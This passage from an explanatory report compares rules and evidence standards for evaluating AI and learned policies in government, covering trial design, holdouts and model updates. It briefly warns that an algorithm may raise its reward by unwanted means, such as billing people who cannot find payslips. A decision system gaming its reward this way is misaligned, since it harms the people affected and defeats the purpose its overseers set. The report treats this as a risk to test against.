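A study gets the lowest rating, whatever its design, if one side of the comparison is a single school or district, because anything unusual about that school or district could explain the result. It also gets the lowest rating if the groups do not overlap on a characteristic that affects the outcome, such as third-graders and second-graders, or if the treated and untreated groups come from entirely different periods.

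The What Works Clearinghouse also requires that an outcome measure plausibly capture what it is meant to measure, give consistent results, be collected in the same way for both groups, and not favour one group by its design. A vocabulary test made up of words taught only to the treated pupils would fail the last requirement.

### Where studies of learned policies would fall

The ratings below apply the published criteria to studies described earlier. The Clearinghouse reviews only education research, so most of the ratings here that use its criteria are by analogy.

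| Study | How it estimated the effect | Maryland level | Clearinghouse rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, child-protection scores | Lottery among households | 5 | Without reservations, if few children are missing from the data |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, health calls (2025 survey) | Lottery, then a survey that most women did not answer | 5 for design, 3 or 4 for execution | With reservations at best |
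| Perdomo and colleagues, dropout warnings | Cut-off score | 4 | Without reservations, if the cut-off is sound |
| Albright, first comparison of bail decisions | Change relative to high-risk defendants | 3 | Probably does not meet standards |
| Saunders and colleagues, Chicago's list | Comparison with similar people | 2 or 3 | With reservations at best |
| Sepsis alert followed by lower mortality | Before and after | 1 or 2 | Does not meet standards |
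| AI Clinician | Off-policy evaluation | 2 at most | Does not meet standards |

Albright's first comparison is treated differently under the two systems. Under the Maryland scale, high-risk defendants are an acceptable comparison group for low-risk defendants if bail decisions for both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. But the two groups' risk levels do not overlap, and risk affects whether a judge asks for bail, so the Clearinghouse would probably treat this as confounding.

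The health-call survey shows how attrition can be understated. Among the women whom interviewers tried to include, about 53% of the called group and 55% of the uncalled group are missing from the results, a differential attrition of 2 points. These figures omit the 23% of women in the called group who never answered the health worker. If the surveyed women were otherwise typical, counting those who never answered raises attrition in the called group to about 64% and the gap to roughly 9 points.

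Under the Clearinghouse's current handbook, reviewers also average all the main findings on one kind of outcome. For the health calls, this would stop researchers from emphasising the three questions out of 22 that showed gains. It would help the child-protection study, whose combined index of hospital visits was significant although none of its six parts was. The researchers had not specified that index in advance, but a Clearinghouse reviewer would probably have calculated something like it.

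The Clearinghouse rates effectiveness separately from study design, so a high design rating does not mean that a programme worked. It would classify the inconclusive result of the Wisconsin dropout study as "uncertain effects".

Neither system fully covers what an agency needs to know about a learned policy. A trial can be rated level 5 on the Maryland scale even if its outcome measure is a poor proxy, such as the weeks of listening counted in the ARMMAN trials. The Clearinghouse's rule against favourable measures comes closer to addressing this problem, because listening was also the reward the algorithm was built to increase. A trial can also receive the top rating for testing phone calls without testing how the algorithm chose whom to call.

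The scales can also be too strict. The replay of nine years of tax audits would count as modelling and get no Maryland score, even though it was good evidence of how much unpaid tax each method would find, a question that can be answered without a causal estimate.

### Britain's guidance on evaluating AI

The British government asks directly for evidence of effects in HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), an annex to its *Magenta Book*, the government's general guide to evaluation. The Evaluation Task Force's *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools* explains that the annex covers how AI tools affect decisions and outcomes, and leaves tests of quality, safety and accuracy to other guidance.

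Under the annex, evaluators should consider an experiment first and rule it out only if it is infeasible or inappropriate. They can randomise who gets access to a tool, when they get it, or who receives encouragement and training to use it. According to the annex, this is easier with digital tools than with most programmes, because an agency can control exactly who uses the software. If an experiment is impossible, evaluators can use a cut-off or a staggered launch.

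They should also write a theory of change that sets out each step by which the tool is supposed to produce results, the assumptions behind those steps, and the harm the tool might do. For the Swiss employment tool, one assumption would have been that caseworkers would read the predictions, which they mostly did not.

Before launch, evaluators should document "business as usual", meaning what staff do without the tool and what results they get. This gives them a baseline to compare the tool against. The design of Amsterdam's live pilot made that comparison difficult.

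The annex also recommends evaluating in stages. A team tests the tool with a few users, then in a larger pilot, and uses quick evaluations to decide whether to continue. After the full launch, it measures medium- and long-term outcomes, and it repeats the full evaluation if the tool or its setting changes substantially. The annex mentions systems that keep learning, which may improve or drift from their purpose. Evaluators should record which model they tested and be open about whether the findings will still hold after it changes.

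One of the annex's hypothetical examples contains an error that matters for welfare agencies. An AI system flags possible fraud in grant applications. Officers with the system reject 10% of 20,000 applications, while officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000. The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups, and the annex concludes that officers with the system did not reject more legitimate applications. But they rejected twice as many applications, so the same share means twice as many successful appeals. If 5% of rejections are overturned, the number rises from 50 to 100. Appeals may also miss people who were wrongly rejected but did not object, as in Michigan.

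Departments do not have to follow the annex, which describes itself as best practice, sets no penalties and gives no one the power to stop a system. It is unclear how many departments have followed it. The annex notes that few impact evaluations of AI in government existed when it came out, and all four of its worked examples are hypothetical.

### The American rules for "high-impact" AI

The main American rules bind only federal agencies. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for running the government. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced a memo from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), Friedler, who helped write the earlier memo, and Selbst find that the new version keeps much of the old structure but gives less priority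 to bias and equity.

An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. The memo presumes that patient risk assessment, crime forecasts, bail decisions, eligibility for benefits and the detection of benefit fraud, among other uses, are high-impact. It does not list tax audit selection, so the IRS has to apply the general definition. Both reinforcement learning and simple models count as AI. As an example of a simple model, Friedler and Selbst cite a score based on logistic regression that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to assess patients' risk.

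The memo does not cover systems that follow only rules written by people, so it could exclude a federal version of Robodebt, even though Robodebt decided whether people owed money. It also does not cover state and local systems, such as those behind Kentucky's bail recommendations and Wisconsin's dropout warnings.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and must complete an impact assessment. The assessment must state the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process and examine the data and possible effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor performance and harm, train the staff who use the system and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human.

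The required comparison with the existing process covers more than accuracy. But the agency can support its expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a written argument may be enough. The memo does not require a comparison group, a later check that the benefit occurred, a minimum accuracy, or a particular statistical test for bias.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB and review it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, and the exemption does not require the agency to learn anything from the pilot. Agencies should still apply the practices to pilots where practicable.

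Whether a use of AI needs extra scrutiny also depends on what counts as a "principal basis". The memo lists screening job applicants as a presumed high-impact use. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not need the extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

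### Canada and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that make an administrative decision about a person or help an official make one. These include systems built entirely from fixed rules, so the directive would cover a Canadian equivalent of Robodebt.

A department must first complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and more human involvement. The department must check that its data are relevant and accurate, test the system for unintended bias before launch, and monitor its results on a regular schedule.

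The Directive also requires departments to publish information on how effectively the system meets the programme's objectives. This is the closest any of the three binding sets of rules comes to requiring evidence of results after launch. But this information need not show a causal effect. An employment office could report that 22% of the people it coached in group A found work, without mentioning that 20% would have found work anyway.

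The EU's AI Act is most explicit about accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate throughout their use, and developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for bias. Both developers and the agencies that use the systems must monitor them. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential benefits and services, as well as several uses in policing. Like the American memo, the Act does not cover systems based only on rules that people wrote.

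Under Article 27, public bodies that use most kinds of high-risk system must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights. They must describe who may be harmed and what they will do about it, but they need not estimate how much anyone will benefit.

The Act does address one causal problem. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk that biased outputs will become inputs for later decisions, as happened in the Oakland simulation. A developer could comply by correcting the data, but that would not show whether the patrols reduced crime.

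None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as many medical devices. The Act's ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime has applied since February 2025.

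### Accuracy duties and effect duties

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Accuracy | Bias testing | Monitoring | Proof that outcomes improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, OMB memo | Binding on federal agencies | Testing required, no set level | Assessment of civil rights effects, no set test | Yes | Expected benefit compared with the existing process, which may be a qualitative argument |
| Canada, Directive | Binding on federal departments | Data must be accurate | Yes, before launch | Yes | Published information on effectiveness, no comparison group required |
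| EU, AI Act | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Yes, at a stated level | Yes, mainly of the data | Yes | No |
| UK, Magenta Book annex | Advisory | Left to other guidance | Evaluators should compare effects between groups | Yes, in stages | Yes, by experiment where feasible |

Regulators could be criticized for demanding accurate predictions while ignoring whether the resulting actions help. This criticism fits the EU's high-risk duties well. It is less fair to the American and Canadian rules, which require evidence of benefits or effectiveness, though weak evidence is enough. Only the British annex calls for a causal estimate, and departments don't have to follow it.

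In the coaching example, suppose an office uses a risk score that is equally accurate for men and women to give all its places to group A, although a lottery would have produced more jobs. Under the EU rules, the office could document the score's accuracy, check it for bias and monitor it without discovering that a lottery would have done better. In the United States, a federal office could argue that the score directs help to the people with the greatest need, without working out how many jobs are lost as a result. An office that followed the British annex and ran a trial could discover that the score produces fewer jobs than a lottery.

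In the United States, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sorts school programmes into four tiers by strength of evidence. The top tier requires a well-designed experiment with a favourable result. The lowest requires only a reasoned case that the programme could work, which is close to what OMB accepts for high-impact AI. Courts reviewing whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious" may demand better reasons, but they do not require an experiment either.

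### Why regulators ask for less than a trial

In its memo, OMB aims to set the minimum number of requirements needed for trustworthy use and to match them to the risk, so that agencies can adopt AI quickly. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as advocates of AI rather than overseers of "layers of bureaucracy".

The memo also has to cover many kinds of systems. Friedler and Selbst mention uses ranging from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' suicide risk, and argue that such rules must be specific enough to follow but general enough to fit every agency. Requiring a randomised trial would make little sense for bullfrog detection, where the agency mainly needs an accurate detector.

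HM Treasury prefers experiments but also wants evaluations to be proportionate. Its conditions for a trial include a clearly defined outcome, a large enough sample and a system that stays reasonably stable during the test. The last condition is hard to meet with a bandit that changes every week, but an agency can still randomise between the whole learning procedure and its current rule.

The EU's approach differs because the Act borrows much of its structure from product safety law. A developer can measure a model's accuracy before selling it, but cannot know whether a school will respond to a dropout warning with tutoring or do nothing. This is a good reason not to make the developer prove an effect on graduation, but a weaker one for asking so little of the agency, which chooses the action and often holds the records of what happened next.

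Governments are reluctant to run trials even when no AI is involved. In *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025) cite the time and money trials take, a shortage of skills, and little political demand for the results. Officials may also assume that a programme already works, or object to withholding help from a control group.

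Jacobzone and colleagues answer the ethical objection by pointing out that a lottery is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether a programme works, and that waiting lists and staggered launches delay help without denying it. To address the cost objection, they suggest using records that agencies already keep and reserving trials for the programmes that matter most. The cost objection is therefore weakest when an agency plans to introduce a system office by office anyway, because it can choose the order by lottery and use its existing records to compare outcomes in offices that have the system with those in offices still waiting.

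## Which evidence to require at each stage of deployment

Several groups of researchers have proposed stricter tests than governments require. Their proposals cover different stages of a system's life, so an agency can combine them.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) outlines a written protocol that starts before anyone builds a model. Developers describe the decision, then answer questions about whether the data measure the right thing, whether the features have a plausible link to the outcome, and whether the results will hold for the people the agency serves. Finally, they weigh the answers against wider considerations such as efficiency. Coston and colleagues want developers to discuss whether a model is appropriate at all. They avoid a yes-or-no checklist because a list of steps to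 finish before launch assumes that the launch will go ahead.

Liu and colleagues recommend estimating a system's effect from past records before launch and running experiments once it is in use. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, propose standards for those experiments. Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, divide the evaluation of AI in international development into four levels: whether the model behaves as intended, whether people use it, whether using it changes what they think or do, and whether it improves outcomes such as health or income. They advise funders not to demand evidence of improved outcomes too early. Henderson and colleagues recommend that agencies stress-test algorithms that keep learning, and that they introduce these algorithms gradually.

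None of these researchers proposes a separate stage for a permanent holdout or for running the policy silently alongside current practice. The case for both is an inference from failures such as the sepsis alerts and Amsterdam's pilot. The researchers also say little about which results should end a project, so the table's last column is entirely inference.

| Stage | Basis for the stage | Result that should stop the project |
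|---|---|---|
| Written causal claim and choice of reward | Published proposals | Nobody can name the change the action should cause, or a way to measure it |
| Test on past records | Published proposals | The policy does no better than a simple rule or current practice |
| Bounds for hidden confounding | Published proposals | Even the best case is worth less than the policy costs |
| Silent running | Inference | The policy fails on live data or flags more cases than staff can handle |
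| Randomised pilot | Published proposals | The results rule out a worthwhile gain, or harm passes a limit set in advance |
| Staged rollout | Published proposals | The gain disappears as the policy reaches more people |
| Permanent holdout | Inference | Several years of results rule out a worthwhile gain |

### The claim, the reward and the option of more places

A causal claim should name the people, the action, the alternative and the outcome. The employment office in the earlier example could write, "Giving the 100 coaching places to group B instead of group A will lead 13 more people to find work within six months." A trial could prove this wrong. The claim that a model "identifies jobseekers at high risk" could be true even if coaching helped nobody.

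To choose the outcome a model should predict, Coston and colleagues suggest that developers write down what they would ask an oracle who knew the future, then compare that question with the data they have. A child-protection agency would ask whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. Its records show only whether somebody reported the family again and whether the authorities removed the child. New reports are recorded for every child, but people report poor families and families of colour more often than other families at the same level of risk. Removals are recorded only if the agency investigated. The agency therefore knows before it fits a model which families' risk each proxy is likely to misstate.

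The agency should also ask how an algorithm could most easily increase the reward. If the answer is something the agency doesn't want, such as billing people who cannot find their payslips, the agency needs a different reward. If it cannot find one, it should end the project.

The claim also has to compete with other uses of the money. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Juan Carlos Perdomo, compares improving a model with serving more people. Let α be the share of people the agency can serve, and γ² the share of the variation in benefit that the model explains. If benefits follow a normal distribution and a linear model, then

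gain from a small increase in α / gain from an equal increase in γ ≈ γ / α.

Suppose a model explains 4% of the variation, so γ is 0.2, and the agency serves 5% of people. The ratio is then 4, which means that serving one more percentage point of the population would add about four times as much benefit as raising γ from 0.20 to 0.21. Improving the model is therefore the better investment only if it costs less than a quarter as much as serving those additional people.

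In the coaching example, better targeting of the 100 places adds 13 jobs. Keeping the risk ranking and paying for 100 more places adds 15, but those places might cost far more than a better ranking, and an office may be unable to increase its budget.

Perdomo limits the result to services that help most people who receive them, and to planners who know their costs and can predict benefit directly. The result does not apply to benefit suspensions, because extending a harmful action to more people does more harm. Planners also still need to measure how much a service helps, since adding places in a programme that doesn't work achieves nothing.

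### Past records and silent running

Wilder and Zhou recommend comparing a model against very simple rules, including single-variable rules. An employment office, for example, might rank people by months since their last job. If a learned policy does no better on held-back records, the office can use the simple rule, which is also easier for staff to maintain after the developers leave.

If the action can change the outcome, the office next needs bounds on the action's effect that allow for hidden confounding. It should stop only if the whole range, including sampling error, lies below the gain that would justify the cost.

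During silent running, the software scores every new case and stores its recommendation, while staff decide as usual without seeing it. The agency learns whether live data arrive on time, how many cases the policy flags, and whether it flags some groups more often. Because nobody acts on the recommendations, the agency can't learn whether the recommended actions would help. It also needs a rule for urgent cases. A hospital could not justify withholding a warning that a patient may be dying unless it had good reason to think staff would notice the danger themselves.

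Silent running also reveals how often the new policy and the current one disagree. This number largely determines how many people a trial needs.

### How large the trial has to be

Wilder and Zhou reserve the term "pilot test" for a small deployment that shows whether a system is feasible, and warn against drawing firm conclusions about effects from one. A pilot can still assign people by lottery and check whether staff open the recommendations and act on them. To support a claim about outcomes, it also needs enough people. The number in each group, or arm, for an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₀ to p₁ at the 5% significance level is

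n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

If 40% of people find work now and the office wants to detect an increase to 43%, it needs about 4,200 people per arm.

Comparing two policies can require far more people. Suppose silent running shows that the learned policy and the current rule disagree about one applicant in ten. The other nine would be treated the same under either policy, so a gain of 3 percentage points among the applicants on whom the policies disagree is a gain of only 0.3 points among all applicants. Detecting a gain that small takes about 420,000 people per arm.

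The office can avoid this by holding a lottery only where the policies disagree.

| Design | Gain to detect | People assigned by lottery | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise everyone | 0.3 points | 840,000 | 840,000 |
| Randomise only disagreements | 3 points | 8,400 | 84,000 |

When the two policies disagree about a person, a lottery decides which one to follow. Suppose both policies fill the same number of places but disagree about 1,000 people, 500 of whom would get a place only under the new policy and 500 only under the old one. The lottery gives places to about 250 people from each group, so about 500 of the 1,000 get a place, as they would under either policy alone.

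This design works only if one person's place does not affect others. Wilder and Zhou point out that a rule for allocating resources operates on a whole population, so an ideal trial would randomise whole populations, which an agency with a single office cannot do. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, also advise choosing the unit of randomisation based on how people influence one another.

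The appropriate unit to randomize may be the official rather than the case. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a lottery determined in which cases judges saw a defendant's risk score. Showing the score made a negligible difference to judges' decisions overall. But judges may ignore information that appears in only some of their cases, so the trial could have understated the effect of showing the score every time. Randomizing whole offices avoids this problem but requires more people. If each office has 100 people in the trial, and outcomes within an office have a modest correlation of 0.02, the required sample roughly triples to 12,500 people, or 125 offices, per arm.

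A serious objection to requiring a trial is that it can take years. An office with 20,000 applicants a year would need about four years to collect 8,400 disputed cases. Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of cases needed from 4,200 per arm to about 7,200. However, the office could detect a gain of 6 points at the usual significance level in little more than a year. Several offices could also run the trial together. If nobody can gather enough cases to detect a gain that would justify the system, the agency cannot find out whether it is worth buying, and a simple rule is the safer choice.

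#### What counts as a failed trial

Wilder and Zhou want researchers to register in advance which outcomes they will measure and how they will look for groups that benefit more. The agency should also write down the smallest gain that would justify the policy. Suppose the trial has 4,200 people per arm and estimates a gain of 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 2.6. If the agency needs at least 3 points, it should stop. If 1 point would be enough, the result is inconclusive, and the agency needs more data or a cheaper policy.

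Liu and colleagues call for clear rules on stopping early, so the agency should set a separate limit on harm before the trial begins, specifying how many lost payments or missed emergencies would end it.

### The ethics of chance and the untested current rule

Some officials object to letting chance decide who gets help. This objection is weaker when the agency randomises only the cases on which two defensible policies disagree, because anyone both policies would serve still gets a place. Liu and colleagues suggest that lotteries may be fairer and more transparent than predictions in some programmes, since precise targeting can concentrate benefits or harms in the same groups year after year. The objection remains strong if the agency already has good evidence that one group urgently needs the service. In that case, the agency should serve that group first and leave it out of the lottery.

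Supporters of a new policy may fairly object that nobody ever tested the old one. Liu and colleagues cite research on American housing vouchers in which the priority categories reflected a loose mix of values, including local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, and were not formally based on how they would affect people's housing. This is a reason to run a trial soon, since a trial tests both rules equally, but not to replace one untested rule with another that costs money to build. If the current rule is unlawful or clearly harmful, the agency should stop using it immediately, whether or not a replacement is ready.

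### Rollout and holdout

A successful trial may not predict what happens at full scale. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial. The non-profit running it had few staff, so the more patients it served at once, the longer each waited.

Coached jobseekers can also take jobs that others would have gotten. If 15 more people find work because of coaching, but 10 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people without coaching, the town gains only 5 jobs. A lottery among individuals would miss this, but a rollout in which the share of people coached varies by town could reveal it. Officials may also pay more attention to a tool while researchers are watching, which is another reason to measure the effect again during the rollout.

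If every office adopts the policy at once, the agency can only compare outcomes before and after. Wilder and Zhou explain how this comparison can mislead when outcomes were already improving. Suppose 40%, 41% and 42% of jobseekers found work in the three years before the launch, and 42.5% in the year after it. The rate rose by half a point, but the earlier trend would have taken it to 43%, so the policy may have done harm. Having offices adopt the policy in an order drawn by lottery gives the agency a better comparison than extending the trend.

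After the rollout, a permanent holdout keeps a small, randomly chosen share of cases under the old policy. Suppose the agency sees 100,000 applicants a year and the old and new policies disagree about 10,000 of them. Holding out 8% of the disagreements, or 800 applicants a year, would affect fewer than 1% of all applicants and give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain after three years.

The agency can test whether the new targeting works better than the old rule by keeping a holdout group under the old rule. To test whether coaching itself still works, it would have to leave some people without coaching, which is easier to justify when there are too few places for everyone.

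The agency should set the dates of its checks in advance. If the policy made no difference, ten independent yearly tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

### Coaching, audits, suspensions and patrols

The importance of each stage depends on how the action affects people. The requirements in this table are inferences from the evidence on each kind of decision.

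| Decision | What the agency must show | What it can assign by lottery | Permanent holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching offer | It helps the people selected | Which rule decides disputed cases | Some disputed cases under the old rule |
| Tax audit | It finds the predicted unpaid tax | Audits of some returns | A small random sample of all returns |
| Benefit suspension | The facts justify it in each case | The checking procedure | Some cases under the ordinary procedure |
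| Police patrol | It prevents crime | Areas or days | Some areas or days with ordinary patrols |

A coaching offer does little direct harm, so the main risk is wasting places on people whom coaching doesn't help. The agency needs the full sequence to find out whether this is happening, but it can tolerate some mistakes along the way.

For tax audits, the agency can skip the bounds and the outcome trial if it claims only that the new model recovers more unpaid tax from returns already filed. Random audits can test that claim. The agency needs a trial if it also claims that audits make people pay more in later years. It should stop if the new model burdens more honest taxpayers than the current score does without recovering enough extra tax to justify the burden.

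An agency that wants to suspend benefits needs evidence about each individual before it considers average effects. No gain for the programme justifies suspending an entitled person's payment, and the agency must never choose whom to suspend by lottery. It can randomly assign cases to one of two checking procedures, as long as payments continue during the check and everyone can appeal. Before launch, staff should investigate a random sample of the suspensions the system would have ordered. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. The project should stop if they find more mistakes than the agency's limit allows.

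Idaho shows what can happen when an agency omits such checks. According to Liu and colleagues, the state cut disabled people's assistance under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, by 20% to 30% without explanation. One of the assessments behind such decisions had never been validated. Experts working for the people affected had to reverse-engineer the system during a long lawsuit and found many essentially arbitrary decisions.

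A patrol affects everyone in an area, so researchers have to randomize areas or days rather than individuals. They also have to measure crime on nearby streets in case it moves there. They need an outcome that depends as little as possible on where officers go, such as victims' reports or a survey. A city has few areas to compare, so its trial may need to run for years or include other cities. The project should stop if crime falls on patrolled streets only because it has moved to nearby ones.

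### Which updates need a new test

When an agency refits its model, an old trial may not apply to the new version. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out when it does. For example, a developer might want to change the alert threshold after a trial in which some hospitals received no alerts and others received an alert whenever a patient's risk score exceeded 60.

If the new threshold is 70, the trial covered every action the new version would take. Patients above 70 received alerts in one group of hospitals, and patients below 70 went without alerts in the other. If the new threshold is 50, the trial has no results for alerts to patients scoring between 50 and 60. If these patients make up 10% of the total, the overall survival rate under the new version could lie within a range 10 percentage points wide.

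Reusing a trial also depends on trust. Doctors may ignore a correct alert if the same model has often raised false alarms. Chen and Oberst therefore assume that, for the same patient and alert, a more accurate model leads to an outcome at least as good as a less accurate one does. Under this assumption, the old trial gives a minimum for the effect of a more accurate version, provided that the trial covered the new version's actions. They recommend including several models in the original trial to cover more actions and test the assumption. The assumption is false if patients for whom two models gave the same output did worse under the more accurate one.

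Applied to public agencies, this reasoning suggests four rules:

- If an update only changes which people receive actions that the trial already tried on similar people, the agency can estimate its effect from the old trial data.
- If it introduces a new action, a new reward or a new kind of applicant, the agency needs a new trial.
- If it changes how staff see the score, or makes the model much less accurate, the agency should test how staff respond.
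- If the law or the labour market changes, the agency should rely on recent holdout results, even if nobody has changed the software.

Accepting every update that looks better is risky. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes simulations in which an AI developer kept revising a statistical decision rule whose false positive rate was supposed to stay at or below 5%. When updates were not validated, or were tested only for improvement, every run deployed at least one version that exceeded the limit. Validating each update against the limit prevented this, although the check also rejected 17 valid updates in one setting. An agency cannot simulate whether coaching will find someone a job, but it can check each update against fixed limits on errors and harm as well as against the previous version.

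### Policies that keep learning

Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to fix the model version during a trial. With a bandit, the agency can fix the learning procedure instead. Weekly adjustments made under the original rules are then part of what the trial tests. If engineers change the reward, the features or the amount of exploration, the procedure is different, and the earlier result no longer shows whether it works.

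Ordinary statistical methods are unreliable for data from a bandit algorithm, because each person's treatment can depend on how earlier participants fared. Gazi and colleagues describe newer methods that produce valid estimates if the algorithm changes its treatment probabilities smoothly. These methods work only for certain kinds of algorithm, and their estimates are less precise than they would be if each person's data were independent. An agency could avoid the problem by running a separate copy of the algorithm in each of many offices and comparing the offices.

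When a policy explores by randomizing some choices, the agency can also use those choices to evaluate the policy, provided it records the probability of each one. Ordinary operation then produces a small trial every week. Henderson and colleagues want agencies to use such data for continuous oversight instead of relying on one-off purchases.

The data are less informative than those from a trial with equal groups. Suppose the algorithm follows the learned policy in 90% of disputed cases and the old rule in a random 10%. The agency would need about 23,500 disputed cases to detect the 3-point gain, compared with 8,400 if it split them evenly. In return, fewer people receive what currently looks like the worse option. Gazi and colleagues review research showing that this trade-off applies generally, so an algorithm that focuses on earning reward during a deployment leaves less evidence about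 effects afterwards.

The random choices also allow comparisons only among the options still in use. If the algorithm chooses between a call and a text message but never follows the old rule, the agency can learn which of the two works better, but not whether either improves on what staff did before.
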